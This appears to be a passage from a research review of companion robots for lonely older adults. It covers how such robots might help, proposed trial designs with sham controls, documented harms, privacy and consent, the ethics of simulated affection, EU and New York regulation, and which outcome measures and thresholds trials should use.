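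A robot might also help by getting people active again. Hyodol's prompts about meals and exercise are meant to do this, and participants in Lee's Korean care-robot study gave a restored routine as one reason they felt better. This explanation suits depression better than loneliness, since behavioural activation, which works the same way, is a treatment for depression. The emotion-recognising robot that Kim and colleagues tested also used behavioural activation, which could account for its results.

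Robots can also bring people together, particularly where there are others around. *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson's trial of PARO, reports that residents talked to and touched the seal more than the home's dog, and that more of them joined in conversations about the seal than about the dog. *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Health Care Populations* describes robots as a shared interest within families. Something similar may have happened with Ryan. After the study, a 93-year-old man who had stopped eating in the dining room was smiling and taking part in the community again, according to the staff member, though his GDS score had fallen by only one point. A robot is less useful as a talking point for someone who lives alone, and the Tokyo robot did not increase its users' contact with other people.

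Finally, the attention may come from humans. Murayama and Takase call the Tokyo robot "operator-mediated", and Hyodol users had counselling. Even in the Ryan study, the residents had six appointments with a research team that wanted to know how they felt. Comparing different kinds of human attention could help show how much empathy itself contributes. Tang, Jiang and colleagues, in *A three-arm randomized controlled trial protocol*, plan to have laypeople phone older adults, with some calls focused on empathy and others on a form of narrative therapy. If the empathy calls worked better, that would make it more plausible that an empathic robot can help, but it would not show that a robot's version of empathy is good enough.

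These explanations can all be true, and they may apply to different kinds of loneliness. Baisch and Kolling, in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, distinguish emotional, social and practical loneliness and point out that researchers don't know which of them a robot relieves. Feeling understood should mainly benefit people who lack a confidant, while help with video calls should mainly benefit people who have lost touch with friends. A single total score on a loneliness scale would not show which kind of loneliness had changed.

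### Active and quiet LOVOT robots

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)* was designed to test whether a more active robot helps more. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine first submitted it to the American trial registry in July 2025 (NCT07102017). According to the plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sixty residents of a senior care centre would spend a month with an active LOVOT robot, a quiet LOVOT or staff-led activities such as board games. The active robot would approach people, follow them and respond to voices by cooing and tilting its head. The quiet one would stay still and respond only with gentle vibrations when touched and slight eye movements. BiotechHunter's copy of the plan adds that the quiet robot's sound would be off.

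This comparison would have been useful because both groups would have had the same warm, soft object for the same 20 to 30 minutes a day. But it would have measured the value of movement and initiative, not emotion recognition.

The researchers then changed the design. On 5 August the trial had a new name but the same three groups, according to Epistemonikos' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025). The November version, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, changes the groups, the age limit (65 instead of 55) and the length (now eight weeks). The new groups receive a LOVOT that they personalise, a standard LOVOT, or visits from a health professional. The planned number of participants is 100 in the summary but 90 in the enrolment field.

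| | Plan in July and August 2025 | Plan from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First robot group | Active LOVOT | LOVOT with a voice and eyes the user has chosen |
| Second robot group | Quiet LOVOT | Standard LOVOT |
| Comparison without a robot | Staff-led activities | Individual visits |
| What the two robot groups differ in | Movement, sound and initiative | Personalisation and what staff say about the robot |

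In the new design, a professional leads the personalising ceremony and later tells users that the robot remembers them, while staff describe the standard robot in neutral terms. If the personalised group does better, the cause could be the chosen voice, the ceremony or the professional's warm words. The individual visits are a good addition because they control for attention, but the entry is inconsistent about their frequency, describing them both as weekly and as 16 visits in four weeks.

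The timing of the change is a bigger concern. The entry now gives 6 May 2025 as the start date, so the researchers rewrote the plan six months after the trial began, when they could already have seen some results. Chang and colleagues' published protocol gives 16 November 2025 as the registration date, but that is the date of the rewrite. It is also unclear whether anyone ran the comparison of active and quiet robots. The trial was due to finish on 1 April 2026, and no results from either design are known. Existing results on LOVOT and loneliness include a pilot, reported by Zhang and Qin, in which 15 single older adults improved over time, but it had no comparison group.

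### Testing recognition with a sham signal

To isolate the effect of emotion recognition, researchers could give everyone the same robot, with the same voice, smile and stock of sympathetic and cheerful replies. In one group, the robot would choose each reply using the software's reading of the user's emotions. In the other, it would use a sham signal, such as a mood score recorded from a different user. Both groups would hear about the same number of kind remarks, but only the first group would hear remarks chosen according to how they seemed to feel.

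Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret.

| Version | Makes emotional replies? | What chooses the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | A fixed script |
| Sham | Yes | Another user's mood scores |
| Recognition | Yes | The software's reading of this user |
| Human observer | Yes | A person watching this user |

If the sham version works better than the neutral one, emotional replies help even when badly timed. If the recognition version works better than the sham, recognising emotion adds to the effect. If only the version with a human observer works better than the sham, understanding the user's mood helps, but the software doesn't yet do it well enough.

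The observer group matters because a sham signal is sometimes right by luck. Suppose that users are in a positive mood half the time, a neutral one 30 percent of the time and a negative one 20 percent, and that the sham scores occur in the same proportions. The sham would match the user's mood in

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

or 38 percent of cases. Software that is right 70 percent of the time would beat that by 32 percentage points, but software that is right half the time would beat it by only 12. A trial of the weaker software could easily find no benefit even if accurate recognition would help a great deal. Researchers should therefore ask users how they feel at random moments and report how often each version matched.

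Each person should have only one version of the robot, since Ryan's residents noticed when theirs changed. It is feasible to keep people unaware of which version they have. In the Pepper trial, Papadopoulos and colleagues kept both residents and care staff from knowing whether a robot had the full cultural software or a limited version. With an English resident, the full version might wave and talk about football, while the limited one might bow and ask about sumo wrestling. But with 12 and 11 people in those groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

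For safety, every version would have to respond in the same way when someone mentions a death or thoughts of suicide, because a sham signal could trigger a cheerful reply, which would be cruel. Excluding these cases would still leave the everyday moods that the software mostly deals with.

Robots that run on language models need a different sham control, because they may have no mood score to swap. Researchers could give the model only a transcript in one group and add the user's voice and face in the other, with equal delays before each reply. The transcript would still reveal a lot about how people feel, so this trial would measure only what the voice and face add.

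The main obstacle is size. The whole effect of the Tokyo robot was 3.1 points on the UCLA scale. If recognition supplied half of a benefit that large, the trial would have to detect 1.55 points. With the Tokyo trial's standard deviation of 5.6 for changes in score, an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires

n = 2 × (2.8 × 5.6 / 1.55)² ≈ 205

people in each group, or about 410 for the recognition and sham versions alone. If recognition supplied a quarter of the benefit, the number would be four times as high. University teams could rarely afford that many robots, but a maker with thousands already in homes could assign new users to different versions by software update.

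## What harms could these robots cause, and do studies look for them?

Most of the harms documented so far are mild. Older people have found robots bossy, felt watched by them, or become confused when a new unit replaced the old one. Worse harms are plausible, such as a robot missing signs of severe depression, or relatives visiting less because the older person has a robot. But few studies have measured these, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

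### Missed distress and false alarms

If relatives or welfare staff rely on a robot to detect when someone gets worse, they may check less often themselves. Software that tends to classify complaints as neutral would then falsely reassure them. Staff may also start to ignore the robot's alerts, including correct ones, if false alarms are frequent, which is likely when few users are depressed.

Regular, contented use of a companion robot can hide a worsening mood, as a Japanese case series shows. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone with RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp. The women had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. One used her robot every day, described it as attentive and wanted to keep it after the study. Over the 18 months,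 her score on the 15-point Geriatric Depression Scale rose from 6 to 11, which would have put her in the high-risk group in the Hyodol study. Her clinicians attributed the rise to advancing kidney disease, not the robot.

The same woman was hard of hearing and had delusions about an imaginary animal that persecuted her. When the robot answered badly or stopped speaking, she sometimes thought the animal had interfered with it. Her delusions stayed much the same and did not shift to the robot itself, so she seems to have used an existing belief to explain the faults rather than formed a new one. A robot that says "I didn't hear you" when its speech recognition fails would make such explanations less likely.

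### Fewer visits from people

A robot could reduce human contact if users prefer it to company or families feel less need to call. An agency could also cut home visits to pay for robots, which would leave people more isolated even if neither they nor their families chose to reduce contact.

*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study in which seventeen older people in London tried a robot running on a language model in focus groups, and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka had it at home for a week. Participants saw some value in it for lonely people, but they worried about privacy, who would have access to such robots, and robots replacing human contact. These concerns were expectations, since a week is too short for a family's habits to change.

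The best measurement of users' contacts with other people comes from the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, where those contacts hardly changed. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of a fifth of them, and too short to show slow changes. A daughter who visits every Sunday, for example, might take months to start visiting every other Sunday instead.

Robots can also lead to more human contact. Korean welfare workers may phone or visit when a Hyodol user reports feeling low. By the end of the study, one of the women with RoBoHoN was going to day care more often and getting more family visits. Her loneliness score fell from 34 to 26, and Nagata and colleagues think the visits may have contributed.

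### Attachment and loss

Two of the five women looked after their robots, one by making hers a cushion and the other by keeping a cooling pack beside hers after it mentioned the heat. This may just be affection or play. Signs of dependence would be giving up other activities, as Martha Lipham did when she skipped bingo, or distress when the robot is away. The people keenest on an artificial companion may also be the most vulnerable. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a Singapore study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried a spoken chatbot. Those who rated their health worse were more inclined to use it, a pattern linked mainly to lower life satisfaction and trouble concentrating.

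Attachment becomes a bigger problem when the robot could permanently stop working. The clearest case involved children. Embodied, the American company behind the Moxie robot, announced in late 2024 that it was closing and that the robots, which relied on its servers, would stop working. For *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), researchers searched social media for videos of the shutdown and found 11 relevant ones among 280 results. They showed 72 adults a four-minute compilation of children in distress, then asked whether someone should have to keep such services running after a company closes. Because the researchers chose clips that showed distress, the videos show that some children were upset but not how common this was. Any talking robot that needs its maker's servers could fail in the same way, including one that an older person has relied on for years.

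Replacing a robot can also cause problems. Partway through the Japanese study, the team swapped its customised robots for the ordinary commercial model, which looked the same. One woman was confused because the swap reset the counter showing how many days she had had her robot. The other four noticed no difference.

Researchers also cause losses when they take robots back. The five women had RoBoHoN for two to five months, lost it for two months, and then had it again for the 18-month study. Their starting scores appear to come from the end of the two months without it. Average loneliness on the UCLA scale fell from 43.2 at the start to 36.0 four months later. If losing the robot had made the women lonelier, part of that fall would be recovery from the loss. The published scores don't include any from before the first robot arrived, so readers can't check whether this happened.

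Two recent papers propose planning from the start for how the use of a companion will end. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on the psychology of grief to design safer endings for people whose AI companion is discontinued. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends supporting attached users and deleting or archiving both their data and what the robot has learned from it. Supporting users can conflict with deleting their data. If a woman's robot breaks and she wants the new one to remember her husband's name, the company needs to have kept that information.

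### Unwanted prompting

Robots such as ElliQ start conversations because lonely people may not do so themselves. This was one of the features that divided the 16 older people interviewed for *Can robots really be companions for older adults?* (Coghlan and Waycott, 2022). Some found ElliQ's suggestions rude and controlling, and one would have thrown it "out the back door". Others feared that relying on a machine would make them lazy or less capable. But some were enthusiastic and could imagine having such a robot as a companion.

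The interviewees were giving their views on a product, not reporting on months of living with it, so they may have been harsher or kinder than real users. But some of ElliQ's users were annoyed too. Speaking first may also be what helps, however, as Ring's small pilot suggested. Participants in Satake's study wanted to be able to control the robot, and letting each user decide when it may speak would be a simple compromise. The setting would have to be easy to find, since someone who can't work the menu may unplug the robot.

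### Recording life at home

A companion robot can hear people argue with relatives, talk to doctors on the phone and cry. RoBoHoN sent speech recordings through Sharp's servers to outside companies for recognition. The researchers explained this in the consent materials, but one woman sometimes felt "watched", and another woman and her daughter worried about privacy. In interviews with the women and their carers, three people mentioned privacy and three wanted the robot to monitor safety and send alerts. The women themselves often had no requests, so the wish for more monitoring seems to have come mostly from their families.

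The robots also record visitors, often without their consent. Older Swedes in workshops with Irfan and colleagues wanted their data kept confidential, and suggested that a robot should check who is speaking before it reveals anything. But they also liked the idea of a robot that would listen quietly while they played a game with friends and discuss the conversation afterwards, which would require storing what the friends said.

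In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), members of community groups asked who owns a well-being robot, who can see the data it collects and whether it serves the user's interests. The paper cites an earlier argument that AI developers may be unable to honour the European right to have one's data erased, partly because they use the data to train models. Hyodol's maker trains its chatbot on users' voice recordings. The company could delete a recording on request, but the chatbot would already have been trained on it.

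Nobody has settled what should happen to the data when the owner dies. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people about this in a study at the University of Manitoba. "We don't know the answers," Xie said in October 2026, and no results are out yet. Intuition Robotics wipes an ElliQ returned after a death, but this doesn't retrieve data the company has already shared with research partners. A daughter might want her mother's last conversations, but the mother might have told the robot things because her daughter would never hear them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't resolve this, because it protects only living people.

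### Is a robot's affection a deception?

The best-known objection to companion robots would apply even if every trial found a benefit. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) starts from the claim that people want to be loved and cared for, not just to believe that they are. A robot can't care about anyone. If a woman feels better because she mistakenly thinks her robot cares, she has not received what she wanted. On this view, a designer who sets out to create that belief wrongs her, even if she is pleased with the result. Hyodol, which greets its owner by saying it has waited all day for them, is clearly open to this objection.

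Critics reply that people can benefit from a robot without holding a false belief about it. In *Robots and reality* (2012), the philosopher Russell Blackford argues that people can enjoy a robot pet without being deluded about it, much as readers of a novel can be moved by characters they know are invented. Others argue that an adult who understands what the robot is and wants it anyway is making an informed choice about her own life, and that overruling her for the sake of the truth would be patronising.

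Coghlan and Waycott's interviews partly support this reply. Several people pointed out that robots only pretend to care, and some found the pretence insulting, but others valued artificial empathy while knowing it was artificial. However, in experiments by Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard once they knew that a reply came from AI. Some of the comfort therefore does seem to depend on who people believe is listening. People who know the robot is pretending may still enjoy its company, but less than those who have forgotten, which would give a maker that wants high satisfaction scores a reason to help users forget.

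In the Singapore study, people who perceived the chatbot as more human-like were less inclined to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concluded that people may not want chatbots "that pretend to be people". This is only indirect support for honest design, because the study did not compare an honest chatbot with one that pretends to be a person. Everyone used the same chatbot, which appeared as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, and the researchers related each person's impressions of it to their stated intention to use it. According to Asian Scientist, people were also more willing to use the chatbot if its responses felt genuine and if talking to it felt socially close. Sparrow and Sparrow could answer that feeling genuinely close to software is the mistake they had in mind.

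In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher is fairly relaxed about robots that act as if they had feelings, but he objects to robots that hide what they can do, for example by looking away while still recording. This objection doesn't depend on a theory of love or care. If a robot's microphone sends speech to several companies, the robot could mislead its user about where her words go, even if its sweet face never fools her into thinking it has feelings.

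The Sparrows' argument also doesn't apply to many of a robot's benefits. A reminder to take a pill works whether or not anyone believes the robot cares, and so does a robot seal that gives care-home residents something to talk about. It applies most strongly to robots marketed as empathetic, and to users who can't keep in mind that they are talking to a machine.

### Consent by people with dementia

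The argument that people can make an informed choice to use these robots assumes that they understand the choice. Someone with dementia may know one day that the robot seal is a toy and worry the next that it hasn't eaten. One can still argue that her comfort matters more than whether she understands what the seal is, but this justifies the robot by her welfare rather than her choice. The evidence that these robots improve welfare is thin. Uenishi and Song (2026) conclude that current research doesn't justify treating companion technology as a standalone remedy for loneliness in dementia.

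A diagnosis doesn't determine whether someone can consent. Under English law, that depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a decision, and each decision is assessed separately. A man might be able to decide that he likes stroking PARO but unable to decide whether a company may keep recordings of his voice for training. Someone else, often a son or daughter, may then have to make the second decision in his interests, and may also be the person who wants the monitoring.

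People who agree to a camera may also forget about it within months, so staff would need to explain it again and watch for signs of refusal, such as turning the robot to the wall. New York's case managers avoid much of this problem by not giving ElliQ to people with dementia. But this excludes some people who might have enjoyed it, and some clients will develop dementia after the robot arrives.

### What the law requires in December 2026

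The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about their face, voice or other physical or behavioural characteristics. Ryan's facial expression software would meet this definition. Software that analyses only words does not, so Ryan's sentiment analysis and Hyodol's daily question about mood would fall outside it. Language models that take in sound directly are harder to classify because they receive the tone of voice but may not have been built to infer emotion from it.

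| Duty under the AI Act | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | The maker | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people exposed to emotion recognition that it is operating | The organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | Mainly the maker, with some duties for the user organisation | 2 December 2027 |
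| High-risk requirements for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate | Mainly the maker | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition covers everyone exposed to it, so it should protect a visiting neighbour as well as the robot's owner. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must be told clearly, no later than their first exposure. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave a gap when the robot is a gift. A municipality that places robots is responsible for informing people because it decides how the robots will be used. But the EU AI Act exempts purely personal use, so a son who buys a robot for his mother appears to have no duty to tell her that it reads her face. A single notice at the start is also of little use to someone with poor memory.

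The high-risk requirements would do more, because makers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and train and test their software on data that represents its intended users. For these robots, that should mean older people's faces and voices. The requirements were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

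New York has regulated AI companions more directly since November 2025. Its law covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (required no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. ElliQ seems to fit the law's definition, whether it reads emotion from a face or from words. The three-hourly reminder will rarely apply to its users, who talk to it only briefly.

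At federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates medical devices from wellness products largely by what the maker claims. Under a policy it revised in January 2026, it leaves low-risk products alone if they promote general well-being and make no claim to diagnose or treat a disease. Loneliness is not a disease, so a company can advertise that its robot relieves loneliness. If the company claimed that the robot treats depression, the robot would become a medical device. PARO has been a medical device in the United States since 2009, while ElliQ is a consumer product even though it can alert clinicians to changes in mood.

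Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but makers of wellness products do not have to. If a user's depression went unnoticed because her family trusted a robot sold as a wellness product, the case might never appear in a public record.

### How many studies measured harm?

Ten studies supply most of the evidence on loneliness and mood: the ElliQ survey, the emotion-recognition study by Kim and colleagues, the Hyodol study, the Ryan study, Lee's Korean comparison, and the trials of BOCCO emo, Pepper, PARO, AIBO and robotic pets. Two of them measured changes in people's contact with others. Murayama and Takase counted monthly contacts in Tokyo, and Lee's *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* measured social isolation. In the ElliQ survey, users reported only whether they felt the robot helped them connect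 with people. Robinson's team observed conversations around PARO but not residents' contacts in general.

None of the ten studies made adverse events a main outcome, though some may have noted incidents in passing. Reviews of related research find similar gaps. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of social isolation, and the studies reported dropout numbers inconsistently. *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults* reports that several studies of rehabilitation robots did not report safety, and warns against treating this as proof that nothing went wrong.

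Harms would be easy to ask about. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* gave care workers a short questionnaire about collisions with the robot, falls it had caused and whether they felt unsafe near it. The researchers recorded no adverse events caused by the robot. A version for companion robots could cover feeling watched, missing the robot when it is away, and seeing less of other people.

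Average scores can hide harm to individuals, so they are a poor substitute for asking about harm directly. Satake and colleagues report that no study in their review found that symptoms worsened, but this refers to each group's average. In the Hyodol study, the average depression score improved while about 19 people moved into the high-risk group. Some of them would probably have got worse without a doll, but nobody appears to have asked whether the doll contributed.

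## What outcomes and trial designs should be required?

No published study of a companion robot establishes all three things a buyer might want to know: whether it relieves loneliness better than a regular phone call, how long the benefit lasts and what the risks are. A single well-designed trial could do so, and public agencies already buy enough robots to run one.

### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
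|---|---|
| Loneliness | Full 20-item UCLA scale in every group, with total scores published |
| Depressive symptoms | GDS and PHQ-9, plus a clinician's interview for anyone at risk |
| Human contact | Number of visits, outings and calls with other people each month |
| Quality of life | A standard questionnaire that doesn't mention the robot |
| Adverse events | The same questions to everyone on fixed dates, plus falls, hospital admissions and deaths |
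| Accuracy of emotion estimates | The robot's estimates against users' own reports from the same moments |

*Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), a report by the consultancy Alma Economics for the UK government, reviewed 50 evaluations of loneliness programmes and consulted 18 experts. The UCLA scale was the most common measure, used in 21 of the evaluations. The experts thought the full version more likely to detect real change than the three-item version, which usually has only seven possible scores, compared with 61 on the full scale. But Alma Economics found no research that directly compared how well the scales detect change, so the case for the full version rests on expert judgement.

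The 20 questions of the UCLA loneliness scale can tire people, especially those with cognitive impairment, so researchers should try it on a few participants first. The questions also don't specify a period, so one person may answer about this week and another about the past year. Many of the experts wanted to add a time frame such as "over the past month". Adding one would do little harm in a randomised trial, because both groups would see the same wording, but it would make comparisons with older studies less exact.

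Trials need to measure depressive symptoms with both the GDS, which suits older people, and the PHQ-9, which has a question about suicidal thoughts that the short form of the GDS lacks. In *Effectiveness of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Telephone Support*, a trial among people with chest pain, the researchers contacted anyone who scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9 or gave the highest answer on suicidal thoughts, and the lead investigator decided whether the person needed a psychiatric evaluation. Trials among isolated people in their eighties should use a lower threshold and call anyone who answers above zero on that question. A clinician should also interview everyone above the usual screening cut-offs at the start and end of the trial, because a questionnaire can't show whether a depressive disorder has lifted.

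The Tokyo trial is a good model for counting human contact. Murayama and Takase used four questions about meeting and phoning people, each with eight answers ranging from never to almost every day. The counts were more informative than participants' comments. Some robot users described more interaction with other people, but the monthly total hardly changed.

*Summary of Screening Tools* (2025), from the Canadian Coalition for Seniors' Mental Health, lists alternatives, including the six-item Lubben scale. But the Lubben questions are mainly about how many people someone sees or could rely on, so a mother's score would stay the same if her daughter began visiting every other Sunday instead of every Sunday. Some scales don't count contact at all. In *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, a protocol for a study of video-calling robots, the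 researchers plan to assess isolation with a questionnaire about how much support people feel they have. Perceived support is worth measuring, but a person can feel well supported and still see nobody for a week.

Trials should measure quality of life because a robot could ease loneliness while making its owner feel nagged or watched. Health economists often use the EQ-5D questionnaire, which lets a buyer compare a robot with treatments such as a hip operation. But its five questions cover mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, so it could miss much of what a companion is supposed to improve. ICECAP-O, a questionnaire for older people, would be a useful addition because it asks about love and friendship, enjoyment, and independence.

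Researchers should look for adverse events even if they expect none. The chest-pain researchers thought serious events unlikely and didn't record them systematically, so they couldn't check that assumption. Trials should also ask the comparison group about adverse events, since people in their eighties fall and go into hospital whether or not they have a robot. A small trial with no serious events is still weak evidence of safety. If none occur among *n* people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). That limit would be about 9 percent for the 34 people who completed the Tokyo trial with a robot, and 1.5 percent for 200 people.

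Researchers need to test how accurate a robot's emotion estimates are for the people in the trial, by comparing the estimates with how users say they feel at random moments. If the software were right 60 percent of the time, they would need about 370 answers to measure its accuracy to within 5 percentage points, or more if a few users accounted for most of the errors. They should report the results separately for people with conditions such as hearing loss or Parkinson's disease, and report how often the software would be right if it always gave the most common answer.

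### Why satisfaction and use are poor substitutes

Satisfaction shows whether people like a service, but they can like a robot that changes nothing else in their lives. In Tokyo, 26 of the 34 people with a robot were satisfied with it. There is nothing to compare this figure with, because people without a robot can't rate their satisfaction with one.

Time spent using the robot is no better as an outcome. Baisch and Kolling studied Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and found that changes in daily use over two weeks were unrelated to loneliness. Someone may talk to a robot for hours because it helps or because nobody has called. If agencies paid makers according to use, they would also reward robots that were hard to stop talking to.

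People who say they feel less lonely "with the robot" may be describing only a small part of their day. New York's ElliQ users spent about 23 minutes a day using it, roughly 2 percent of their waking hours. Some may have felt its company for longer, since it sits in the room all day, but their answers to this question don't show whether they did.

The robot's own mood readings are the least suitable substitute, because a software update could change them overnight and the comparison group has none.

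### CoBot-I-7 and the UCLA scale, item by item

Andruszkiewicz gives short labels for eight questions in the CoBot-I-7 survey of ElliQ users, so the company seems to have counted the question about life overall separately from the seven in the survey's name. The table matches each label with the closest UCLA items, numbered as in the full scale.

| CoBot-I-7 label | Closest UCLA items |
|---|---|
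| Good company | Lacking companionship (2); finding companionship when you want it (15) |
| Connect with others | Part of a group of friends (5); close to people (10); people you can talk to (19) |
| Outside world | Left out (11); isolated from others (14) |
| Healthy habits | None |
| Mentally active | None |
| Cheer when sad | No one to turn to (3); people you can turn to (20) |
| Less lonely with robot | Feeling alone (4) |
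| Life overall | None |

Ten UCLA items have no close match. Eight of these are mostly about the depth of people's relationships:

- being "in tune" with the people around you (1)
- having a lot in common with them (6)
- no longer being close to anyone (7)
- having interests that others don't share (8)
- having relationships that aren't meaningful (12)
- having no one who knows you well (13)
- having people who really understand you (16)
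- having people around you but not with you (18)

The other two items are about feeling outgoing (item 9) and shy (item 17). An independent team cited by Alma Economics judged two of the 20 items unrelated to loneliness, presumably these. The UCLA scale isn't perfect, but a woman who misses being understood could show it on several items. On CoBot-I-7, she could truthfully report that ElliQ is good company and cheers her up, and get an excellent result while still missing being understood.

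CoBot-I-7 also can't provide a starting score, because people can't judge a robot's company before it arrives. A comparison group that receives phone calls can't complete it either, because they have no robot to judge. Researchers could replace "the robot" with "the calls", but they would then be comparing opinions of two services instead of people's loneliness.

The UCLA scale offers more protection against people who agree with everything. Eleven items are negative, such as feeling left out, and nine are positive, such as feeling close to people, for which the scoring runs in reverse. Someone who answers "always" to everything scores

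11 × 4 + 9 × 1 = 53

which is close to the midpoint of 50. Judging by their labels, the CoBot-I-7 questions all run in the robot's favour, so someone who agreed with everything would give it a perfect result.

A fall in UCLA scores could still be hard to interpret. Several items, such as those on companionship and feeling alone, don't mention people, so a user might count the robot. Researchers should therefore publish the average change on each item. If only items 2, 4 and 15 improved, that would suggest that users had gained a companion in the robot but were no closer to anyone else, which could still be worthwhile. CoBot-I-7 remains useful for comparing two versions of a robot or finding out what annoys users, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of loneliness.

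### How much improvement would matter?

The minimal important difference is the smallest change in score that matters to the patient. *Measurement properties of the Short Form-36 (SF-36)* explains the two main ways researchers estimate it. An anchor-based method compares changes in score with another sign of improvement, such as patients' own judgement of whether they feel better. A distribution-based method uses only the spread of scores, often taking half a standard deviation as the threshold. This is easier, but it doesn't use patients' judgement of whether they have improved, so the result may not match what matters to them.

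There is no well-established threshold for the full UCLA scale that comes from lonely people's own judgements. The 7 points that Murayama and Takase called meaningful were another trial's result. With a standard deviation of 10, half a standard deviation would be 5 points. Researchers can also work out how far one person's score must move before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation:

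1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The scale's reliability in Tokyo was 0.91 at the start, so with a standard deviation of 10, a "reliable change" is about 8 points. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of online therapy, puts reliable change on a nine-item version at 2.7 to 2.9 points, on a scale from 9 to 36. Neither figure shows whether people would value a change of that size.

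Thresholds for the GDS have the same weakness. *Optimal dose and type of exercise to improve depressive symptoms* uses 1.3 points (0.4 standard deviations) or 1.6 points (0.5), but these values depend on how much scores vary in the sample. Scores varied more among Hyodol users, so half a standard deviation there would be 2.0 points. In *Validity and test–retest reliability of the Swedish version*, very old people took the 15-item GDS twice, on average two days apart, and the researchers concluded that one person's score must change by at least 3 points to exceed measurement error.

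A common rule for improvement on the PHQ-9 is a fall of 5 points. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* traces this rule to Löwe and colleagues, and *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* still uses it. The scale's developers set a stricter standard for people who start at 10 or more, whose scores must halve and end below 10. England's talking-therapy services count a change as reliable only if it is at least 6 points, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*. The chest-pain trial accepted 3 points or 20 percent.

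With so many thresholds, a maker could choose one after seeing the results. The table applies several of them to the average changes in the Hyodol study and to the difference between groups in the Tokyo study.

| Threshold | Result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| GDS, 1.6 points | Fall of 1.64 (Hyodol) | Yes, just |
| GDS, 2.0 points | Fall of 1.64 (Hyodol) | No |
| PHQ-9, 20 percent | Fall of 23 percent (Hyodol) | Yes |
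| PHQ-9, 3 points | Fall of 1.10 (Hyodol) | No |
| PHQ-9, 5 points | Fall of 1.10 (Hyodol) | No |
| UCLA, 5 points | Difference of 3.1 (Tokyo) | No |

The 5-point PHQ-9 rule did not suit the Hyodol users, whose average starting score was 4.87. A useful threshold must account for people's starting scores. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) did this in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, using data from two depression trials with 1,122 people. They defined the threshold as the change at which someone with a given starting score has a 50 percent chance of saying they feel better.

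Robot researchers could find a threshold for the UCLA scale in a similar way. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough*, interviewed 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. Each time, patients completed the depression questionnaires and rated how they had changed. Adding one such question about loneliness to a robot trial would cost almost nothing. The comparison group's answers would be especially useful because gratitude for a robot couldn't affect them.

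Some people can benefit even when the average improvement is below the threshold. In Tokyo, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 5.6. If those changes were normally distributed, about 41 percent of people with a robot improved by at least 5 points, compared with 22 percent of those without, a difference of roughly one person in five. Some of the 5-point changes in both groups would be measurement error. Trials should report the percentages of people who improved and got worse, using a threshold chosen in advance.

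### How to design the trial

Random assignment is essential, and the person who enrols participants must not know or be able to guess the next assignment. Otherwise, a well-meaning case manager might save a robot for a client who seems keen. Trials can easily meet this requirement by having a computer or an outside office reveal each assignment after the person has enrolled, even though participants will later see whether they have a robot. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash nevertheless dropped it, along with the requirements on blinding, when they rated the quality of studies, on the grounds that robot studies rarely meet it.

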